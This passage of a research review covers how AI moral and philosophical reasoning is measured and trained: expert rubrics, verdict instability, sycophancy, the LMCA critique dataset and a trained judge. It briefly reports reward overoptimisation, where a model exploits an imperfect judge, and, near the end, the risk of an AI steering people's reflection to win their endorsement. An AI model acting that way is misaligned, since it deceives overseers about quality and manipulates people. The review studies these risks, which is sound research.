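| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained 5,748 points that the experts' lacked, while the experts' contained 2,542 that the models' lacked, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar had chosen dilemmas where the experts seemed to have the most unique points, so the ratio might be higher elsewhere. In one dilemma, a music journalist was asked to celebrate a band whose singer faced credible allegations of misconduct. Only the expert's rubric included the point that the other members might be blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the journalist's lifelong love of the band as a possible source of bias.

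Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many expert criteria broke the benchmark's instructions, which called for criteria that most good responses would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. For example, one criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice could set. The rewritten version requires the answer to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the user's reasons for hesitating. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, in a process that changed 44% of the criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

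### Whether longer lists mean better judgement

The rubric-writing test shows that a model may be able to name a consideration it leaves out of an answer. But the 3-billion-parameter Llama model covered nearly as much of the experts' rubrics as the leading models. Either this kind of moral knowledge is common even in small models, or the judge accepted loose matches. A cruder check of all 500 public dilemmas used a numerical measure of similarity to compare criteria and found a close match for only 53.5% of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar warn that this measure can fail to match criteria that express the same concern differently, so it may be too strict.

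Language models did most of the judging, and one of them, GPT-5.4, was also being evaluated. It helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the best ratio, 4.44 to 1. Its rubrics were also the longest of the 11 models'. In one sample, model rubrics had about 27 criteria per dilemma, compared with the experts' 23, which gave the models more chances to make unique points.

Many of those points were about how to write an analysis. The largest group, which Zhu and Lazar label practical wisdom or framing, includes connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. Without this group, the ratio falls from 2.26 to about 1.6. The experts contributed slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878).

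The rewriting may have fixed one fault but made the criteria too general. The benchmark's instructions also required experts to make criteria specific to each dilemma, and more general criteria are usually easier to meet. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Scoring the deliberately poor essays that the benchmark's experts also wrote would be a useful check. If the new criteria raised those essays' scores by 18 points too, the rewriting would simply have lowered the standard.

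An adviser can list every relevant consideration and still judge badly. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad while her father is ill. Two advisers list the same points: her duty to her father, her career, her brother's offer to help and her father's wish that she go. One advises her to stay because daughters should care for their parents, and barely considers what her father wants. The other explains why his wish and her brother's offer make it reasonable to go. A rubric that only checks whether each point is mentioned would score them equally.

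The benchmark has criteria for weighing, but Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics cannot fully test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasons given. They also concede that they cannot tell whether the models scored below, at or above human level, because no people did the open-ended task in their comparison. Their work therefore weakens the case that models reason badly about morality, but does not show that models reason better than philosophers.

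### Verdicts that shift

An adviser who weighs reasons well should reach the same verdict when only irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 conflicts posted to the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the original posts and gave 129,156 verdicts on edited versions.

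Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than noise, since models changed their verdicts 4% to 13% of the time on unchanged posts. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, flipped 24.3%. Some of these flips may be defensible, because a neutral narrator is more believable than someone defending their own actions. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend. Verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time when the researchers varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model gave its explanation before or after its verdict.

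In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In dilemmas with a clearly right choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered one small model's average probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points. In harder dilemmas, the passages moved the models' probabilities by 10 to 21 points on average. Apart from GPT-4.1, the models given these passages had 3 or 4 billion parameters, so the largest effects may not apply to leading systems.

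An adviser may also change its verdict when someone disagrees. A good adviser learns from objections, so sometimes it should, but the change should depend on the argument instead of on who objects. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, along with suggested answers that the models had not favoured. GPT-4o came to favour the suggested answer 91% of the time when told that the answer was its own earlier one, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much less affected by the source, though they would move towards views further from their own.

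In another experiment, a model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself that had been assigned positions. When all three copies opposed the model's answer, the two less capable models lost confidence in it in 91.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for the more capable ones. Several of the more capable models became more confident in their answer when one copy supported them and two opposed them. The more capable models were therefore more independent, but not necessarily better at telling a good objection from a bad one.

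These results matter for the comparison with Appiah because those raters saw only one AI answer per dilemma. An adviser could write 50 persuasive answers, yet some of its verdicts might have been reversed if the reader had described the dilemma differently. People have the same weakness. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Nobody has given ethicists and models the same altered dilemmas, so we don't know which are more consistent.

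### Where the ability comes from

Preference training may have made models better moral advisers, but none of these studies tests that. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were trained on vast amounts of human writing as well as on human feedback, and GPT-4's training data included many of Appiah's earlier columns. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who tested GPT-4, told Scientific American that it had learned to "pretend to be Dr. Appiah", which sounds more like successful imitation than learning from comparisons.

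Zhu and Lazar suggest that models may acquire moral concepts in pretraining, while later training shapes which considerations they select and how they organise an answer. The small models' results fit this idea, since their rubrics were nearly as complete as the leading models' but their open-ended answers scored much lower. However, the small and leading models also differed in their pretraining.

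Later training could also favour some moral theories over others. When Chiu and colleagues asked models to reason within five named theories, average scores were highest for Kantian ethics (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%), and lowest for a form of social contract theory (56.7%). The researchers suggest that human feedback may have encouraged this, but also that the two highest-scoring theories may be more common in academic writing. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, but it does not establish the cause either.

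An experiment could separate these explanations by training three copies of the same pretrained model on different data. One copy would learn only from ethicists' written advice, a second from ethicists' comparisons of the model's own answers, and a third from lay raters' comparisons of the same answers. Ethicists from different schools who had not helped with the training would then compare advice from all three copies with new advice from the best human writers. The experiment would work only if ethicists' ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from, which researchers have begun to study using philosophical arguments.

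## Training a judge of philosophical arguments

A model can learn from philosophers' ratings only if philosophers rate arguments consistently, and they have disagreed for centuries about questions such as free will. Philosophy has no list of correct answers to check ratings against, and no experiment will produce one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith counts philosophy among the fields that rely on "just thinking about it", where people have agreed much less often than in the sciences. Researchers have nevertheless trained a model to judge philosophical arguments with some success, but nobody has yet shown that training against this judge makes a model write better philosophy.

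### Rating critiques instead of conclusions

The judge learned from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) explains why the experts rate critiques of positions rather than the positions themselves. Nobody can establish whether utilitarianism, which tells people to produce the most wellbeing overall, is the best moral theory. But its supporters and opponents can agree on a good deal about the objections to it. One objection is that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others seems wrong, even though more people survive. This challenges the theory's central claim but relies on intuition. Another is that the theory runs into problems when the amount of wellbeing is infinite. That is harder to dispute, but it matters little to someone who defends utilitarianism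 only for finite cases.

The experts give each critique a score from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** how much of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can work out what it means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing.
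- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

The overall score starts as a critique's strength multiplied by its centrality. Suppose a position holds that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would cut that by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. The expert then adjusts the overall score for qualities such as insight, clarity and accuracy.

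One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9.

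### How far the experts agree

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate a sample of 52 critiques. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. They were instructed to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

Before the discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines the criteria. Afterwards, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. The scores from GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 tests, differed by 0.17. The final average included each rater's own scores, which makes the raters' differences from it smaller. A fairer comparison uses 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper rated. Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14, and GPT-5's scores differed from those ratings by 0.21.

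The raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on its conclusion. This is the result the method needs, although it is a single case. Three large disagreements survived the discussion, and one of them was about what a text meant. The other two are more revealing:

- **Freedom.** The position says that lack of money never makes people less free, because only interference by others can. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that they are equally unfree to walk. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison.
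- **Housing.** The position says that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic mix, by relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have taken this right into account.

A rater who puts equality first could easily find the housing critique weaker than a rater who puts liberty first would. Rating critiques therefore keeps raters' values out of many judgements, but not when an argument depends on an intuition or on how much one value matters.

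The experts may also agree partly because they think alike. Four of the six belong to the same team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. A reward based on these ratings would therefore mostly follow one person's standard of argument rather than a consensus.

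A model's score on LMCA is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Because the experts' ratings contain some noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models still scored well below that.

### Teaching the ratings to a model

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to teach the experts' ratings to Qwen 3.6-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

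1. **Ask for one digit.** The model reads a position and a critique, then rates the critique from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning.
2. **Average the probabilities.** If the model gives a 60% chance to 7 and a 40% chance to 8, its rating is 7.4.
3. **Train towards the expert's rating.** The target is a bell curve around that rating, so near misses cost little. If only the average counted, the model could rate a middling critique 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.
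4. **Test on new critiques.** The researchers repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the data into training and test sets.

The experts had recorded scores but few comments, so there was little written reasoning to copy. The researchers also point out that writing ideal reasoning for each critique would demand much more of experts than rating the critique. Judgements are again easier to collect than demonstrations, even when the model is learning to judge.

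The main test checks whether the model puts two critiques of the same position in the right order. A correct order gets no penalty, and a reversed order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's scores. For example, if the expert gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.6 for reversing them and 0.3 for rating them equally. The error is the average penalty.

Training reduced the error on all five divisions of the data and closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. Those runs made three passes through the training data, which turned out to be too few. On one division, the researchers continued to twelve passes and also tested the judge on Mandarin translations of the critiques.

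| Training | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run halved the error in English, although it trained on 262 critiques instead of 343. In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning. The two errors come from different samples, so they don't show that the smaller model matched Opus 4.8.

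Most of the improvement came from giving bad critiques lower scores. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained judge gave 29% of them at least 0.9, and the trained judge gave none of them that much. For human-written critiques rated equally low, the share fell from 10% to zero. The untrained judge may have given high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the argument was bad. But some of the model-written critiques were included because other AI judges had overrated them or disagreed about them, so 29% probably overstates how often the untrained judge would make this error on ordinary text.

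A judge could do well on this test by learning that critiques in a model's style are usually bad. The researchers checked for this shortcut by rewording the critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage. It had therefore learned more than particular wordings, though it might still rely on cues that rewording doesn't change, such as how specific an objection is.

This test can't show that the judge has surpassed the expert, because any disagreement with the expert's ranking counts as an error, even if the judge was right. It also doesn't show that the judge can rank two excellent critiques, which it must do to train a model that no longer writes bad ones.

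### From judging arguments to writing them

The obvious next step is to reward a model for writing critiques that the trained judge rates highly. The researchers propose this, but expect the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. LMCA offers a way to measure the results, and reports that a model shown three critiques of a position with their expert ratings can rate a new one fairly accurately. But to show that the writing model had really improved, experts who had not supplied the training ratings would need to compare its critiques with those of strong human writers.

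The closest experiment used a different judge and produced a discouraging result. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 E4B, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. Logic-checking software confirmed that each dilemma involved two duties and that nobody could fulfil both. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair itself, in both orders, and training rewarded the winning arguments.

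| Result on other tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive without becoming a better judge of moral questions. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature the researchers measured. During training, the model's arguments came to contain fewer reasons introduced by "because" and fewer concessions.

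The judge compared arguments reasonably well. When it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first, it agreed with people about which was better 78.5% of the time. This was evidently not enough to make its approval a good guide to moral judgement. The result doesn't show that training against the LMCA judge would fail too, because this model was small and learned from its own verdicts instead of expert ratings.

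### The ladder argument

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, describes how judging might take AI far beyond human philosophers. The argument has four steps:

1. People can recognise better philosophy than they can write.
2. Philosophers can therefore grade AI systems and train them until they are somewhat better than most philosophers.
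3. Those systems can grade the next generation, which can grade the one after that, and so on.
4. The graders assess "competence, not agreement", so the process doesn't just spread their own opinions.

Bentham's Bulldog supports the first step by saying it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a celebrated moral philosopher, is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy as well as he does. Someone replying on Forethought's site asks why anyone should believe this holds in general. Parfit is a weak example, because most readers know his reputation before they read his work. LMCA supports the claim only a little, because it shows that experts can agree about which critiques are bad, but not that they can rank critiques that are better than any they could write. Researchers could test the claim by giving graduate students unfamiliar, anonymous arguments by leading philosophers and by other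 graduate students, and asking them which are better.

Even if people can recognise better philosophy, training may not turn that ability into better writing. Optimising against an imperfect judge can produce arguments that only look better, as in the earlier cases of overoptimisation. This is harder to notice in philosophy because no later test will reveal the mistake.

How far skill can rise depends on how much better than its own work each generation can still recognise. Suppose human philosophers have a skill of 100 and every generation can grade work up to 10 points above its own level. Ten generations would reach 200. If the margin halves each time, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, skill will never pass 120. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the margin might run out, but would find it surprising if it did so abruptly. A gradual decline like this one would still limit the total gain.

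Mistakes can also build up over generations. If each generation's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with the previous generation's standard, and the errors are independent, the tenth generation's grades have a correlation of 0.35 with the original standard. Some of that change could be improvement, but the philosophers who set the original standard would have trouble telling improvement from drift.

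The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gives a little evidence about this, because learning to argue also changed how the model judged arguments. Training made it a less consistent judge, and it failed to give a clear verdict on 47.3% of all pairs, up from 33.5%. On pairs where it gave a clear verdict both before and after training, it chose the argument people preferred about equally often both times. A larger model with better feedback might do better.

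### Grading skill without grading conclusions

The last step of the ladder is hardest on contested questions. The experts who wrote rubrics for moral dilemmas gave similar marks to good essays on opposite sides, so graders can partly separate skill from conclusions. Raters using LMCA's rubric can't do so completely, because they have to estimate whether a critique's claims are true, and sometimes the claim is the contested conclusion itself, such as that God exists.

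Bentham's Bulldog also allows an argument's conclusion to count against it in extreme cases, because someone who concludes that the Earth is flat has probably reasoned badly. Moral philosophers disagree about which conclusions are that bad. Some would say that an argument for killing one innocent person to save five must contain a mistake, while many utilitarians would accept its conclusion.

The post considers whether an ideal Kantian, who puts duty and respect for persons first, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. The ladder could then lead to two sophisticated philosophies that never converge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is "far from obvious", because people who become competent enough in biology learn that evolution is true, and people who become competent enough in philosophy may similarly learn which moral theories are true. The post also argues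 that philosophers now know that logical positivism is false, although serious philosophers once believed it.

Fossils and genes can count against a biologist's theory no matter how well the biologist argues, but moral theories face no similar test. Logical positivism held that only logical or checkable statements have meaning. That principle is neither logical nor checkable, so it had trouble meeting its own standard, and a grader could see the problem without already rejecting the theory. Kantians and utilitarians have looked for a comparable flaw in each other's views for two centuries, but neither side has persuaded the other.

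The ladder therefore has a problem whether or not graders consider conclusions. If they ignore conclusions entirely, the best Kantian and the best utilitarian essays earn the same reward, and training improves both without favouring either theory. If they consider conclusions, training may favour one theory, but perhaps only because the original graders favoured it.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI systems separately and trusting them where they agree. Agreement would be weak evidence if they had all learned from the same books and websites. A more informative test would start one series of AI systems with Kantian graders and another with utilitarian ones. If the two series' conclusions moved closer with each generation, the graders' starting views would be less likely to explain the agreement. If they moved apart, a developer would again have to choose between outlooks. Across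 all the possible methods, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions.

### Choosing methods by their record

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to avoid relying on philosophers' grades. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several very capable AI systems to reason by different rules. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. They would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as maths, physics and forecasting, and ask the systems with the best records philosophical questions.

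In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Shulman argues that progress is possible even in fields that people now treat as subjective, because some people perform better in them than others. In forecasting, we can easily identify those people by comparing their predictions with what happened. But to identify who is better at philosophy, we would already need the kind of judgement that the plan was meant to replace.

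The plan also assumes that methods that work well on checkable questions will work well on uncheckable ones. If the system that prefers simple principles does better in physics, that shows that simple laws describe the physical world well, but morality may not be simple. If the two systems do equally well in physics and forecasting, their records can't settle a moral question on which they disagree. A system could also reason perfectly from mistaken moral intuitions and never discover the mistake.

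The LMCA results give mixed evidence on whether skill carries over. More capable models were generally better at judging critiques, which favours Shulman's assumption. But extra reasoning made little difference in the 2025 tests. Companies train this reasoning mainly on maths and coding, and Cooper and colleagues' best guess was that the training doesn't generalise to philosophical questions. Newer models may be different, since Opus 4.8's error fell from 0.065 to 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning.

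In the discussion on Forethought's site, one person suggests also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. Another objects that this still requires a method for deciding which answers are right, and says people should ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Shulman's plan could rule out systems that reason badly about everything. Choosing among those that reason well would still take philosophical judgement, and Kantians and utilitarians might judge differently.

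### Philosophy that people would endorse

The ladder and Shulman's plan both aim at correct answers, but some philosophical questions may not have any. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith proposes aiming instead for the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. One example in the essay is using pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral ideas to this case, but people could still care about extending them in their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. Teaching philosophy to an AI system might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it maths.

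Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. Sufficiently advanced systems will probably have the ability, so the greater challenge is getting them to reason in ways people would endorse. Carlsmith recommends using both excellent human examples and the best human judgement of work that people couldn't have produced. The most useful examples would show people applying a principle to a new situation, rather than making the broad theoretical arguments found in most academic papers.

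Under this target, a model surpasses a philosopher if it reaches conclusions that the philosopher would accept after more and better thought. The ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian don't have to reach the same conclusions, because each could be right about what their own side would endorse. But a developer who trains one model for both sides has to choose whose reflection determines the reward. Carlsmith recognises that people might endorse different philosophies. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned to, and doesn't take a strong stand on either.

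Nobody can observe what people would think after ideal reflection. A developer could approximate it by giving raters time, the best arguments from each side and a chance to revise their verdicts, much as LMCA's raters did in their meetings. The approximation becomes less reliable if an AI system guides the reflection. Carlsmith warns that such a system might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it is presented. Rewarding endorsement could then favor the system that steers people best. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign people with similar starting views to different AI guides. If each guide's group reached a different view, the guides would be shaping the conclusions, and the raters' endorsement would be poor evidence of what they would think for themselves.
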